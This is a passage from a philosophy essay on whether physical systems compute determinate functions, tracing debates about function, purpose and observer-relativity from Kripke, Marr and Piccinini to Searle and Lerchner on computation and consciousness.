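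Kripke seems to be right, then, that physical facts about what a device does and would do don't settle which of its outputs are errors. Whether only a designer's intention can settle this is a separate question.

### Purposes that people assign

The obvious source of a calculator's purpose is its designers and users. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* notes that happening to carry out arithmetic does not make an object a calculator, because people have to make a calculator intentionally. In practice, designers express their intention in a specification, which defines what the device has to do. An output that departs from the specification is an error, even if the device produces it reliably.

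Tracing a device's purpose to its designer's intentions easily allows for error, but a designer who writes "the device shall add" may, for all the sceptic can tell, have meant quus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this objection to theories that locate purposes only in people's heads, since a head is one more physical thing. *Quadders and Zombies* (2024) presents a related argument that the physical facts do not fix what anyone's thoughts are about. The encyclopedia offers an alternative, based on David Pears's commentary on Wittgenstein, in which the intention lies in how people use the specification to test the device and justify their verdicts. That seems a fair description of how engineers work, but it makes a calculator's purpose only as definite as the practice of the people who test it.

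Assigned purposes cannot explain minds in general, because assigning a purpose requires a mind. As Burgess remarks, a designer must already have a brain.

People can also change an assigned purpose without altering the program. Bishop and Nasuto describe a chess program that first controls the pieces in a game against a human opponent and then controls a strip of coloured lights in an interactive art installation. Each lamp corresponds to a square of the board, and the piece on that square determines the lamp's colour. They conclude that, apart from human practices, there is no fact about what the program is doing.

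The change of use also changes what counts as an error. Suppose a fault makes the program move a bishop through one of its own pawns. This is an illegal move in the chess game, but on the strip a couple of lamps change colour, as they do after any ordinary move, and visitors see nothing wrong. A program that shuffles the same two pieces back and forth breaks no rule of chess but makes a dull exhibit.

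Bishop and Nasuto's conclusion is stronger than the example supports. The program's use does not affect which lamp patterns can follow which, and a visitor who knew chess might work out that the lamps were following its rules. Someone could also insist that the program is still a chess program that an artist has borrowed for a light show, just as a shoe is still a shoe when someone hammers in a nail with it. This view puts the designer's intention above the user's. Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View*, extends Kripke's argument to physical computers in general and discusses users who stipulate what a computer computes. He admits that it is hard to say which user gets to do this, or what the user would have to know, and leaves the question open.

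Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), treat computers as tools that express the intentions and commitments of the people who design and use them. Bishop and Nasuto retell Winograd and Flores's example of "display hacks", programs that grew out of operations on symbols unrelated to pictures. When a video display treated the contents of memory cells as coordinates, regular figures appeared, some containing circles. Even the designer had not had circles in mind, so Winograd and Flores regard the natural description, that the program is drawing a circle, as one an observer adds afterwards. If a faulty memory cell dented one of the circles, that would not be an error unless somebody had by then started using the program to draw circles.

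### Purposes that nobody assigns

Burgess quotes the Oxford English Dictionary's definition of a function as an "activity or purpose", and thinks natural selection provides only the activity. On his view, an artificial heart is for pumping blood because its inventor made it for that, but a Darwinian can say only that a natural heart pumps blood, not that it is for pumping blood. Several philosophers of biology disagree, and their theories try to explain how a heart that nobody designed can be for something, and so can fail at it.

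Robert Cummins's 1975 account defines function without appealing to purpose. On his account, a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system. The heart's function is to pump because pumping helps explain how the body circulates blood. But the heart's thumping helps explain how a doctor can examine a patient by ear, so someone studying that capacity can equally say that the heart's function is to thump. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the main criticism of such accounts is that they leave no room for malfunction. A heart that can no longer pump contributes nothing to circulation, so on this account pumping is no longer its function, and the heart is not failing to do anything.

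Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander instead look to the past. On their selected-effects account, a trait's purpose is whatever past effect explains why natural selection favoured it. According to *Rethinking Biological Functions*, this account and the causal-role account have dominated the literature since the 1980s. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood and animals with such hearts left more offspring. Earlier hearts also thumped, but thumping did not help hearts persist, so it is not their purpose. A heart that cannot pump has the same ancestry, so its purpose is still to pump, and it is failing to do so. The selection that fixed this purpose happened long before anyone could describe it.

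Buechner argues, in Feser's summary, that natural selection cannot rescue functionalism, because for any program it might have given us, another has equal survival value. An ancestor who quadded, with a threshold in the trillions instead of 57, would have raised just as many children as one who added. This is a good argument against the idea that selection made the brain an adder rather than a quadder. It does not undermine the claim that hearts are for pumping, or that a brain has malfunctioned when it overlooks a lion, because failures of those kinds did cause deaths.

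Gualtiero Piccinini bases a thing's purpose on what things of its type contribute now. Fuentes gives his 2020 definition in *Computational Systems as Higher-order Mechanisms*. A causal role is the function of a type of thing if and only if things of that type, by performing it, make "a regular contribution to a goal of organisms", such as survival. A heart pumps, thumps and produces the electrical signals that an electrocardiogram records, but only the pumping helps the animal survive, medical care aside. The definition allows for malfunction because it applies to types. A heart that contributes nothing is malfunctioning because it belongs to a type whose members regularly do contribute. Piccinini uses this idea of purpose in his mechanistic account of computation, on which a computer is a mechanism for processing inputs according to a rule.

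The definition can also cover calculators, since people are organisms and calculators serve their goals. But what counts as a malfunction depends heavily on how we sort things into types. If Wandel's marble machine were the only one of its kind and had never worked, there would be no regular contribution for it to fall short of. Someone would also have to decide whether a six-toggle machine belongs with the adders or with machines for finding remainders.

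Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) ground purpose in self-maintenance. They define biological functions as causal relations subject to closure in a living system. Roughly, a part helps to maintain the organisation of the whole and depends on that organisation for its own existence. A heart pumps blood to the body's cells, including its own, which would die without it. On their account, the organism's current organisation sets the standard, so a heart that pumps weakly falls short of what the organism needs now, whatever its ancestry. It is less clear how the definition applies to a part that contributes nothing, such as a blind eye, because that part no longer seems to meet the condition for having a function.

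Someone could also hold that purposes are a basic feature of nature and need no further source. Buechner is unsympathetic to this idea. Feser, an Aristotelian, takes it seriously but warns that a materialist who accepts it must abandon the conception of matter that philosophers have had since Hobbes and Descartes.

### Which purposes depend on an observer

| Account | What fixes the purpose | Can a thing fail at it? | Kind of dependence |
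|---|---|---|---|
| Designers and users | People's intentions and practices | Yes | Observer-relative |
| Selected effects (Millikan, Neander) | Past effects that explain why selection favoured the trait | Yes | Relational |
| Contribution to goals (Piccinini) | What things of that type regularly do for organisms | Yes | Relational for organs, observer-relative for calculators |
| Self-maintenance (Mossio and colleagues) | The organism's current organisation | Yes, at least while the part contributes something | Relational for the part |
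| Causal role (Cummins) | No purpose, only a contribution to the capacity under study | No | Depends partly on which capacity someone studies |

A calculator's purpose is observer-relative even when no observers remain. If humanity died out, a calculator might still be for adding, but only because somebody had once intended it to add. Hearts pumped blood for hundreds of millions of years before anyone thought about them, and if the selected-effects account is right, that was their purpose all along. On this account, a heart's purpose is relational because it depends on evolutionary history, so an exact duplicate formed by chance would not have it.

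Under Piccinini's definition, some purposes depend on how people interpret a thing and others don't. A calculator contributes to people's goals only if they read its display as numbers, while a heart contributes to survival whether or not anybody knows what it does. The heart's purpose in self-maintenance is still relational, because a heart on its own in a dish has no purpose of this kind. But nearly everything that purpose depends on is inside the animal, so an exact duplicate of the whole living animal, however it came about, would also have a heart that was for pumping.

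John Searle would reject most of this. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), he argues that even natural functions depend on observers, because we call an effect a function only if we already value something it serves, such as survival. If we thought the most important thing in the world was to glorify God by thumping, he says, we would take the heart's function to be thumping. A defender of the selected-effects account can answer that pumping explains why there are hearts and thumping does not, whatever anyone values. That explanation doesn't by itself show that a heart ought to pump, and Searle may be right that the "ought" comes from us. Even so, whether a heart does what earlier hearts were selected for doesn't depend on an observer.

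## How far a purpose settles what is computed

A shop uses a cash register to work out what customers owe. The vision scientist David Marr (1982) used this purpose to explain why the machine adds. He held that to understand a device that processes information, people need to know what it computes and why that is the appropriate thing to compute, as well as its method and hardware. Marr argued that the rules people find natural for combining prices leave only one operation, addition. If he is right, a purpose can pick out a single mathematical function.

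### The cash register

Marr gives four conditions, each a rule of shopping that corresponds to a property of addition. The last column of the table shows whether each condition holds if prices x and y are instead combined by taking the cube root of x³ + y³.

| Condition | In the shop | The cube-root rule |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Buying nothing costs nothing, and adds nothing to the cost of something else | ∛(x³ + 0³) = x |
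| Order | The order in which the cashier receives the goods makes no difference | ∛(x³ + y³) = ∛(y³ + x³) |
| Grouping | Splitting the goods into two piles makes no difference | Either way, three items cost ∛(x³ + y³ + z³) |
| Refunds | Buying an item and returning it costs nothing | ∛(x³ + (−x)³) = 0 |

Marr calls it "a mathematical theorem" that these conditions define addition, but the cube-root rule meets all four. Under that rule, two one-dollar items would together cost about $1.26, and a three-dollar item and a four-dollar item would together cost about $4.50.

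Many other operations also pass. Mathematicians call a set with such an operation a commutative group. The marble adding machine loses the last carry, so it gives the remainder of the sum after division by 64. It passes if all prices are whole dollars from 0 to 63. To refund a $31 item, the cashier enters 33, which returns the total from 31 to 0.

An ordinary cash register would follow the cube-root rule if someone relabelled it. Suppose they painted "2" on the key that moves the wheels forward by 8 and "3" on the key that moves them by 27, and re-marked the wheels to match. Pressing the key for 1 twice would still take the wheels to their second position, but that position would now read 1.26. This is the same kind of change as swapping the lights on the half adder. Addition and its relabelled versions all meet Marr's conditions, so those conditions cannot be used to distinguish them.

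We can exclude the cube-root rule by further requiring that each item raise the bill by its own price, whatever is already in the basket. Under the cube-root rule, the first one-dollar item raises the bill by a dollar and the second by only 26 cents. If every item raises the bill by its own price, the total for items priced x and y has to be x + y. Requiring consistency between currencies is not enough to exclude the cube-root rule, because pricing everything in cents multiplies its total by 100, as it should.

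This is close to demanding addition, but shops have a reason to demand it. A customer who buys two one-dollar items on separate trips hands over two dollar coins in total. If the shop charged $1.26 for both together, strangers would soon pool their purchases to pay less. Marr explains his rule about piles as associativity, which requires only that the register's result not depend on how the cashier groups the items. The cube-root rule meets this requirement, though it would be excluded if Marr's rule were read as a rule about the coins handed over.

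Together with the practice of counting out money, the purpose of a cash register explains why it should add, but the purpose doesn't determine which wheel position stands for 7. Marr treats that as a separate choice of representation, which the manufacturer makes. He wanted explanations of the same kind for vision, but a visual system has no manufacturer to make that choice.

### Piccinini's mechanistic account

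Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account of computation is meant to cover both calculators and brains. On this account, a physical system computes if it is a mechanism whose purpose is to process "vehicles" according to a rule, and the process is medium-independent. Vehicles are the physical states the system works on, such as voltages.

Fuentes explains medium independence with two of Piccinini's examples. A mousetrap can use springs or a laser that drops a cage, but it has to act on a mouse. A device that raises one number to the power of another can be made of anything, and so can the states it works on, provided they can vary in enough ways to stand for the numbers. Marr mentions a noughts-and-crosses machine that two engineers built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set. The philosopher Corey Maley objects, in Fuentes's summary, that a cylinder lock responds only to the pattern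 of cuts on a key, so it would seem to count as a computer too.

A rule, meaning a map from inputs (and perhaps internal states) to outputs, is required mainly to exclude devices that generate random numbers. Shagrir doubts that the requirement excludes even these, since they obey the laws of nature and reliably produce digits.

The account therefore relies mainly on purpose to separate computers from everything else. Someone could describe a stomach by equations that ignore what it is made of, but its purpose is to digest food, which is a chemical task, so it doesn't count as a computer. Planets don't count either, because they follow rules but have no purpose. Shagrir objects that the account would seem to make the stomach a computer if some abstract feature of its activity, such as a point of equilibrium, turned out to help the animal survive. He also asks why the purpose of an animal's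 visual system should be to compute a mathematical function, when the animal benefits from finding the edges of objects.

Even if purpose shows that a system computes, it still has to show which function the system computes. Piccinini appeals to the "maximal task", the one that uses all the inputs and outputs the system can distinguish. The three-level circuit, which counts as AND or OR depending on how people group its middle voltages, would then compute the full three-valued function rather than either of those. Piccinini argues that a device that did less than it could would be needlessly expensive to build.

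Fresco and colleagues reply that engineers build such devices all the time. The arithmetic unit of a computer's processor has more inputs than any one operation needs, because some of them select the operation. Natural selection does not guarantee economical designs either. These examples show that the maximal task is at best a rule of thumb. It may be good evidence of what a device is for, but a device can be for a task that uses fewer of its distinctions.

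Piccinini also allows a system's surroundings to help determine what it computes, but only the immediate ones. For a nervous system, he thinks, these extend no further than the sensory receptors and the muscle fibres. This keeps the account close to what physiologists can measure. But a muscle or a motor can also have three levels of response, as the robotic arm does, and then its movements don't settle the grouping any more than the voltages did.

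Shagrir considers whether the environment could settle how to group the movements. If a large movement reaches an apple and a medium one doesn't, the medium movement might belong with no movement. But a medium movement might reach small apples. He accepts that some fact about the environment might settle every such case, but says nobody has shown this.

### A plankton with two purposes

Fresco and colleagues do look further out, and theirs is the fullest attempt to use purpose to decide between computations. Their main example is an imaginary plankton, loosely modelled on the arrow worm, with two light receptors. Each receptor distinguishes darkness, dim light and bright light, and the animal drifts, swims sideways or swims upward in response. Its behaviour has the same pattern as that of the three-level circuit.

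| Light on the two receptors | Movement | Grouping for feeding | Grouping for dispersal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dark | Drifts | 0 | 0 |
| Any other combination | Swims sideways | 0 | 1 |
| Both bright | Swims upward | 1 | 1 |

In one setting, the response helps the plankton to feed by making it swim upward, toward food near the surface, when both receptors are in bright light. Fresco and colleagues therefore group sideways swimming with drifting, and dim light with darkness, which makes the response AND. In another setting, the response helps the plankton to get away from others that compete for the same food. Swimming in either direction helps, so sideways swimming belongs with upward swimming, dim light belongs with bright light, and the response is OR.

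The purpose also affects what counts as an error. Suppose the plankton swims sideways when both receptors are in bright light. On the feeding reading, its output was 0 but should have been 1. On the dispersal reading, the output is correct. If it swims sideways in complete darkness, the output is correct on the feeding reading and wrong on the dispersal reading.

Fresco and colleagues start inside the system and look outside it only if the internal facts are compatible with more than one computation. Within each region, they consider nearer effects before more distant ones. If a part inside the plankton used the light system's output and responded only to the signal for upward swimming, the computation would be AND, and nobody would need to ask about feeding. If the part responded instead to the signals for both kinds of swimming, the computation would be OR. A plankton with parts of both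 kinds could compute both functions at once. If a part that uses the output could itself be interpreted in two ways, the search would have to continue outwards.

This rule requires a trait to have several purposes, some more immediate than others. A heart contracts, which pumps blood, which delivers oxygen, and all three must count as its purposes. The philosopher Justin Garson holds that only a trait's most immediate effect is its function. Fresco and colleagues reply that biologists regularly name less immediate functions, and that these help explain why the trait exists. For example, animals have a pancreas partly because the insulin it secretes regulates blood sugar. This reply also helps with Shagrir's question about vision, since computing a mathematical function and finding edges could both be purposes of the visual system, one more immediate than the other.

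The plankton example works better for dispersal than for feeding. When the animal needs to get away, it makes little difference whether it goes sideways or up. But in the feeding case, Fresco and colleagues describe sideways swimming in dim light as part of a random exploration. If exploring helps the plankton find food and drifting doesn't, then all three movements matter to feeding, and the three-valued function fits that purpose better than AND does. Piccinini's maximal task would have given the right answer here. Purpose can still settle which function is computed, but the answer depends on details of the animal's life that a one-word label like "feeding" may leave out.

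Fresco and colleagues conclude that nothing computes independently of the purposes and uses that surround it. They call this the contextual computation thesis. A system's physical structure may support both AND and OR, but the system computes one of them only when something uses that one and the system has the purpose of computing it.

### The migrated plankton and the Swamp-consumer

The thesis has two consequences that many people will find hard to accept, and Fresco and colleagues accept both.

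Suppose half of the plankton population moves to the waters of another continent and thrives there. The part that used the light system's output still helps the animals survive, but its help no longer depends on that output. The light system then computes AND in the plankton that stayed behind and computes nothing in those that moved, although their physical structure has not changed. In the new waters, the system still has the purpose of computing AND because of its ancestry, but it does not fulfil it. Over many generations, it may lose that purpose.

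This would be odd for a calculator. If a clerk keeps typing sums into a calculator after the office has stopped reading the results, most people would say the calculator is still adding. Someone who agrees with Fresco and colleagues could reply that it seems to be adding only because the clerk, or we, could read the display at any time, whereas nobody can read the plankton.

The other case concerns a duplicate without a history. One plankton has two evolved parts that use the light system's output, one as AND and the other as OR. A second plankton is physically identical, but only its AND part evolved, and its copy of the OR part came into existence by chance. Fresco and colleagues call this copy the Swamp-consumer, a name that recalls Swampman, Donald Davidson's imaginary duplicate of a person. The light system in the first plankton computes both AND and OR, but in the second it computes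 only AND, even while the Swamp-consumer is using it as an OR gate. If this use regularly helps the plankton, the system may in time acquire the purpose of computing OR.

These problems have different sources. The Swamp-consumer is a problem because Fresco and colleagues base purposes on past selection. Piccinini rejects historical theories of purpose for this reason. Shagrir reports that Piccinini thinks a visual system would compute what it does now even if the computation had no history. Under a theory that bases purpose on present contributions, the Swamp-consumer's use of OR could count at once. That change would not help with the migrated plankton, whose light system has the history it needs but no present use. Anyone who wants computation to depend on use has to accept that a system can stop computing when the use stops.

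A defender can reply that relational facts behave this way. A woman can become a widow while she is asleep, without any change in her body. That answer is fair, but it implies that scientists can't always find out what a system is computing by examining it more closely.

### Content instead of purpose

Shagrir thinks that what a system's states stand for settles which function it computes, but he does not hold that every change of content changes the computation. He says that if a calculator's 0 and 1 came to stand for apples and oranges, it would carry out the same computation as before. How physical states are grouped depends on which of them share a content.

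Fresco and colleagues think purpose gives the same result as content with fewer assumptions, since hearts and legs have purposes but don't represent anything. Most theories that base representation on purpose add a further condition, such as Kim Sterelny's requirement that a system track the same thing by several different cues. The plankton's light system might fail to meet this requirement and still be an AND gate. If purpose alone can settle the grouping, one of the main reasons for appealing to content disappears.

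Shagrir replies with a case in which content and purpose pick out different computations. Suppose the three-level circuit is connected to an arm that moves only when the output is high. If the circuit's task is to move the arm, low and middle count as the same value, so the circuit computes AND. But suppose also that the low output stands for apples and the middle and high outputs stand for oranges. To explain how the system sorts apples from oranges, a scientist would have to treat the circuit as computing OR. Shagrir adds that scientists do give explanations of this kind, for example of how a visual system detects edges, and call them computational.

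Shagrir's case depends on the claim that the middle output stands for oranges. The arm never responds to the middle output as it does to the high one. If content comes from purpose, something else in the system would have to use the middle output as a sign of oranges, and sorting fruit would then also be one of the circuit's purposes. The conflict would be between two purposes, and Fresco and colleagues already allow a circuit to have two. Shagrir's case is stronger if content can come from something other than purpose, such as a regular connection between oranges and the middle output.

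Shagrir also considers that purposes might explain contents. He says this would not count against his view, because content would still determine the computation. The two sides would then disagree about very little. He accepts that designers or users may supply the content of a laptop's states, so part of what a laptop computes may depend on people. He leaves open the possibility that the contents of brain states do not depend on anyone.

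### Computation without choosing a purpose

Joe Dewhurst avoids both plankton cases by leaving purposes out. He identifies a computation with the physical table of inputs and outputs, so he doesn't need to ask whether the three-level circuit is really AND or OR. He agrees with Shagrir that a gate has no definite logical function until someone attributes or identifies a content, but he doesn't think the logical function is part of the computation.

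On this view, the migrated plankton's light system still computes, and a chance duplicate does too. But Dewhurst admits that his argument, taken to its extreme, might imply that no two systems ever carry out the same computation, and that he is unsure how to respond. He suggests that experts could say which physical properties are relevant to what they want to explain. Shagrir points out that if the experts ignore the difference between a two-level and a three-level circuit because both serve as AND gates, they are using the logical function to classify computations after all.

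Dimitri Coelho Mollo instead holds that the pattern in the table, whatever the voltages, determines which computation a system performs, and that the physical mechanism explains how the system carries it out. He treats which logical function the system performs as a separate question, and grants that answering it may well require facts about the surroundings or about content. On his account, a device with three levels is never computationally equivalent to a device with two, which he thinks is right because the three-level device can do more.

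Coelho Mollo could accept nearly everything that Fresco and colleagues say about feeding and dispersal as an account of which logical function the plankton's response serves. He would deny only that it establishes what the plankton computes. This is partly a dispute about the word "compute", but it also affects how much purpose can settle. If Coelho Mollo is right, purpose may help determine whether a system computes at all, but the pattern alone determines what it computes.

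### Whether brains compute at all

All of these philosophers assume that some natural systems compute, but Michael Kirchhoff (2025) denies this in *The Idealized Mind*. He says that "the brain does not literally compute" and compares neural computation to ideal gases, which are useful in models but do not exist.

His main example is the theory of edge detection that Marr helped to develop. The theory describes early vision as computing ∇²(G ∗ I), where I is the brightness at each point in an image, G ∗ blurs the image with a bell-shaped curve, and ∇² takes second derivatives, which measure how quickly the rate of change in brightness itself changes. In *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, Kirchhoff points out that this assumes a continuous image without noise, a blur that extends to infinity, and perfect precision. Neurons have none of these. He concludes that they do not compute the function,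 just as real gases do not meet the ideal gas model's assumption that molecules never attract one another.

In the discussion that followed, the philosopher Frances Egan asked whether, on Kirchhoff's view, her pocket calculator adds. Kirchhoff answered that if it adds only under an interpretation, that doesn't show that it actually adds. Egan replied that we "can't somehow force the mathematics into the world" and that a physical system can at most have a causal organisation that people can interpret as addition.

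Kirchhoff does not conclude that nothing computes. In *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, he says that a computer cannot carry out the exact edge-detecting operation either, but can approximate it as closely as anyone likes. He also says that computational models give us no evidence that nervous systems compute, which is a more cautious claim than the one in the book's summary. In *Comments on The Idealized Mind*, Maley accepts that some models do not describe computations that a nervous system could literally perform, but objects that this doesn't show that nervous systems perform none.

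Maley seems right about this. If a computer can count as computing when it only approximates a function, then idealisation alone cannot disqualify a retina that approximates the function less closely. The argument also barely applies to AND and OR, which involve no infinities. The plankton's light system would be noisy, but every electronic gate is noisy too.

In his exchange with Egan, Kirchhoff insists that a system must not only be interpretable as computing a function but must in fact compute that function and not another. Egan's answer does not meet this demand, because the half adder's causal organisation can be interpreted both as addition and as the rule for the swapped lights. Purpose is one candidate for what determines which function a system computes. Kirchhoff devotes a chapter of the book to criticising Piccinini, and thinks that he too attributes to the nervous system rules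 that belong only to the scientist's model.

### What selection leaves open

Bishop and Nasuto raise a similar objection to Marcin Miłkowski's appeal to natural selection. Miłkowski holds that an evolved mechanism's role in the organism's survival justifies its computational description, without an engineer or interpreter. Bishop and Nasuto accept that evolutionary history narrows the range of suitable descriptions. But they say that a computational description also requires decisions about which physical states count as the same, what counts as an input or output, and which physical changes count as steps. They argue that natural selection favours mechanisms that do useful things, but "does not inscribe a unique computational description" into them.

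The plankton example shows that selection can settle at least some of this. Suppose that swimming sideways and swimming upward both took the plankton's ancestors away from their competitors, that drifting did not, and that this is why the response spread. Then the two kinds of swimming belong together because of what they did for those ancestors, not because a biologist grouped them. Bishop and Nasuto argue that one mechanism with one evolved role will still support several incompatible computations, but their evidence is the gate with two voltages, which is AND or OR depending on which voltage people call 1. That example is about how people label the voltages, so it doesn't show that selection leaves the grouping open.

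The grouping will not always be so clear. Sideways swimming might have helped the ancestors nearly as much as upward swimming, or helped only in some years, and then history may not settle whether the response has two values or three. Fresco and colleagues also assume that there is some natural way to sort an animal's continuous motions into drifting, sideways swimming and upward swimming. They acknowledge that they have not explained what makes a motion one of these and not another. Bishop and Nasuto could fairly object to this, though a grouping can be vague without depending on an observer.

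Bishop and Nasuto are right about labels. Even when feeding completely fixes how the plankton's movements are grouped, upward swimming can be labelled either 1 or 0, and swapping the labels throughout turns AND into OR without affecting how well the animal feeds. Fresco and colleagues acknowledge this in a note and set the problem aside. Selection could still establish that upward swimming counts as one outcome and the other two movements count as another. Piccinini would say that this grouping is all there is to the computation, and that whoever writes the description chooses whether to call it "AND" or "OR".

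Bishop and Nasuto draw a stronger conclusion: "Computation does not happen in nature; it is described of nature." They reason that the physical facts about a mechanism do not include a unique computational description, so the description must depend on someone who gives it. But some relational facts do not depend on an observer, such as which movements helped a plankton's ancestors, and this fact makes some groupings correct and others incorrect. Such a fact does not settle whether the plankton's response is AND or OR, or whether a device adds or follows a relabelled version of addition. For the cash register, people settle this by matching the numerals to coins.

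## The argument that experience needs no outside observer

A cash register adds because people match its numerals to coins, but nobody has to interpret a toothache for it to hurt. Several philosophers, and more recently some AI researchers, think this difference refutes computational functionalism. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Whether a system has an experience does not depend on anyone's assigning it one.
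2. What a system computes does depend on someone's assigning it.
3. Nothing observer-relative can constitute something that is not observer-relative.
4. So computing does not constitute experience.

The third premise is the least controversial. Suppose a toothache consisted entirely in a brain's running a certain program, and the brain ran that program only because a scientist had labelled its states in a certain way. Then the tooth would not have hurt if the scientist had not labelled them that way, which contradicts the first premise. The third premise is about what an experience consists in, not what causes it, so it is consistent with the fact that losing money can cause a headache even though money is observer-relative.

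The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because computing could be an indispensable part of what makes some system conscious even if it is not enough alone. Bishop and Nasuto discuss a comparison by Chrisley (2026) with motor racing. A McLaren is not enough to win a Grand Prix, since the team also needs a skilled driver and a good pit crew, but the car may be an indispensable part of one winning combination. Bishop and Nasuto reply that the physical processes in a conscious system would produce the consciousness by themselves, and that "computation" would only be our description of some of those processes. This reply assumes the second premise, as does most of the case against computational functionalism considered here.

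### Searle on syntax

The second premise comes largely from John Searle's *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). He had argued in nearly the same words in his 1990 address that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". By syntax he means the symbols a computer manipulates and the rules for manipulating them. A physicist can measure an object's mass but cannot measure whether it is the symbol 0.

In Searle's better-known Chinese Room argument, a person who knows no Chinese follows a program for answering questions in Chinese. Searle concludes that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding what they mean. His later argument, which he says he should have seen ten years earlier, is that physics alone is not enough to make anything a symbol.

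Searle accepts that a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall that runs WordStar, but thinks this would not help. He says explorers might find natural objects shaped like chairs, but not objects functioning as chairs unless somebody used them or regarded them that way. Similarly, a neuroscientist might find a pattern of events in a brain that matches a text editor's program, but could not discover that the brain was running the editor. He therefore holds that "The brain is a digital computer" has no clear sense, so it isn't even false.

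Searle's example is seeing a car approach. A computational model of vision takes in information about the light on the retina and prints a sentence such as "There is a car coming toward me". In a person, the light starts a series of electrochemical reactions that results in a visual experience. Searle says this experience is as concrete as a hurricane, whereas the model's output is a sentence only to someone who can read it.

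Searle allows that some computation needs no outside observer, but only where there is already a conscious mind. Someone consciously doing long division on paper is following rules, and this explains what they write, whether or not anyone is watching. A calculator, in his view, only behaves as if it were following rules.

The philosopher John Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, agrees with Searle about machines but thinks "observer-relative" is the wrong term. A laptop doesn't start computing when someone looks at it or stop when they look away. It computes because its designers at some point assigned the digits 0 and 1 to two kinds of electrical state. They either did this or did not, so whether the object is a computer is an objective fact, whatever anyone now thinks. Preston compares computers to currency. A piece of paper is money if a central bank has given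 it that status, and two countries could assign the same piece of paper different values, such as one dollar and five pounds.

Letting the designer's purpose settle what a system computes improves on Searle's wording, because it explains why a calculator forgotten in a drawer is still a calculator. But the objection to computational functionalism remains, because whether someone has a toothache doesn't depend on what a designer once decided, any more than it depends on what a dentist now thinks.

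Ronald Endicott criticised Searle at length in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (1996). In Preston's summary, Endicott objects that some ways of treating an object are correct, and that this depends partly on the object. Preston accepts this but thinks Searle's main point still holds. The designers could not have assigned the digits to just anything, but they could have called the high voltage 0 instead of 1 without losing anything.

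### McLean's map and territory

Euan McLean makes this argument in a series of posts from 2024. According to *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness*, computation is fuzzy and belongs to our map of a system, while experience belongs to the territory, so experience cannot be computation. McLean's confidence in computational functionalism as an explanation of experience fell from about 80 per cent to about 30 per cent.

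McLean openly assumes realism about experience, the view that there is an objective fact about which processes have experiences. The argument is much weaker without this assumption. Someone who thinks there is often no definite fact about whether a creature such as a snail is conscious could accept that interpretation plays a part in both computation and experience, although this is harder to believe about one's own pain than about a snail's experience.

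The word "fuzzy" can also mean either having vague boundaries or depending on an observer. Nobody can say exactly where a mountain ends, but people did not make it a mountain by labelling it. If computation were fuzzy only in this way, it would have borderline cases without being observer-relative. The second premise requires the stronger claim that a computation does not exist unless someone assigns it.

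### Lerchner's mapmaker

*The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner, 2026), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, argues for this stronger claim. It begins with a standard diagram of implementation.

```
A  ───→  A′      computation
↑ f      ↑ f
p  ───→  p′      physics
```

In the simple mapping account of implementation, physics takes a device from state p to state p′, the rules of a computation lead from A to A′, and a mapping f must match the two transitions, so that f(p) = A and f(p′) = A′.

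Lerchner then locates each part of the diagram. On his account, the machine contains only the physical states, which are the bottom row. The abstract states are concepts in somebody's mind, which that person formed by drawing out what many experiences have in common, as people form the concept of red from seeing red things. The mapping is an association in the same person's mind. Lerchner calls this person the mapmaker because "observer" sounds too passive for someone who has to form the concepts and choose the symbols.

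Computer engineers might object that their machines have separate states regardless of what anyone thinks. Lerchner replies by distinguishing two processes. In discretization, a device physically settles into a stable state, as when a transistor holds at 5 volts. In alphabetization, a mapmaker assigns such states to a fixed set of symbols, such as 0 and 1, which physics alone cannot do. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event, but it doesn't affect the computation because the mapmaker has decided to count both voltages as the same symbol.

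But the surrounding equipment often groups the two voltages too. A gate that switches at 3 volts responds to both in the same way, even if everyone has forgotten what the circuit was for. The mapmaker still has to label the state "0" and choose a grouping where the equipment doesn't determine one.

Lerchner's main example is a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. With one key for interpreting the voltages, the series is a melody, such as Beethoven's Fifth Symphony. With other keys, it is a stream of stock market prices, the melody played backwards, or noise. Nothing in the voltages favours any of these readings, so he concludes that the computation cannot be intrinsic to the physics.

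The symphony opens with three Gs and an E flat. Suppose the device represents these notes with the voltages 3, 3, 3 and 2. The same voltages could stand for share prices of 40, 40, 40 and 37. But they could not stand for the four notes in reverse, because the first 3 would have to mean E flat and the next one G. A reader could avoid this only by changing what the voltages mean partway through, much as Jack Copeland's proof about walls lets a memory cell move from place to place. So the voltages rule out some readings, but they leave open whether the series is about notes or prices. A functionalist can reply that this is a question about what the states stand for, since the pattern, three of one thing and then one of another, is the same in both.

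From the role of the mapmaker, Lerchner concludes that functionalists have the order of events wrong.

| | Order |
|---|---|
| Functionalists, according to Lerchner | Physics → computation → consciousness |
| Lerchner | Physics → consciousness → concepts → computation |

Lerchner argues that a conscious being has to exist before there can be concepts, and concepts have to exist before anyone can assign symbols to them. Computation depends on those symbols, so it cannot explain consciousness. Making a program more complicated would not change this, and neither would giving it a robot body, because engineers would still have calibrated its sensors to turn voltages into numbers. Lerchner allows that an artificial system might be conscious, but because of its physical make-up, not its program.

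### Objections to Lerchner

Alex Bogdan objects to Lerchner's step from concepts to consciousness. Lerchner accepts that an algorithm can sort images into clusters and find the statistical centre of the red ones, but denies that this gives it the concept of red, because it has no experience of red to unify the cluster. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *computation enables action exploding the simulation fallacy*, Bogdan says that Lerchner "treats genuine concept possession as if it must already presuppose phenomenal consciousness", and so risks deciding the issue by definition.

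This seems to be a serious problem. If having a concept only requires sorting things and using the results, then the mapmaker who assigns a system's symbols need not be conscious, and consciousness need not come before computation. If having a concept requires experience, then Lerchner needs a separate argument that nothing computes unless someone with concepts in this sense has assigned its symbols, and the fact that engineers have experiences doesn't provide one.

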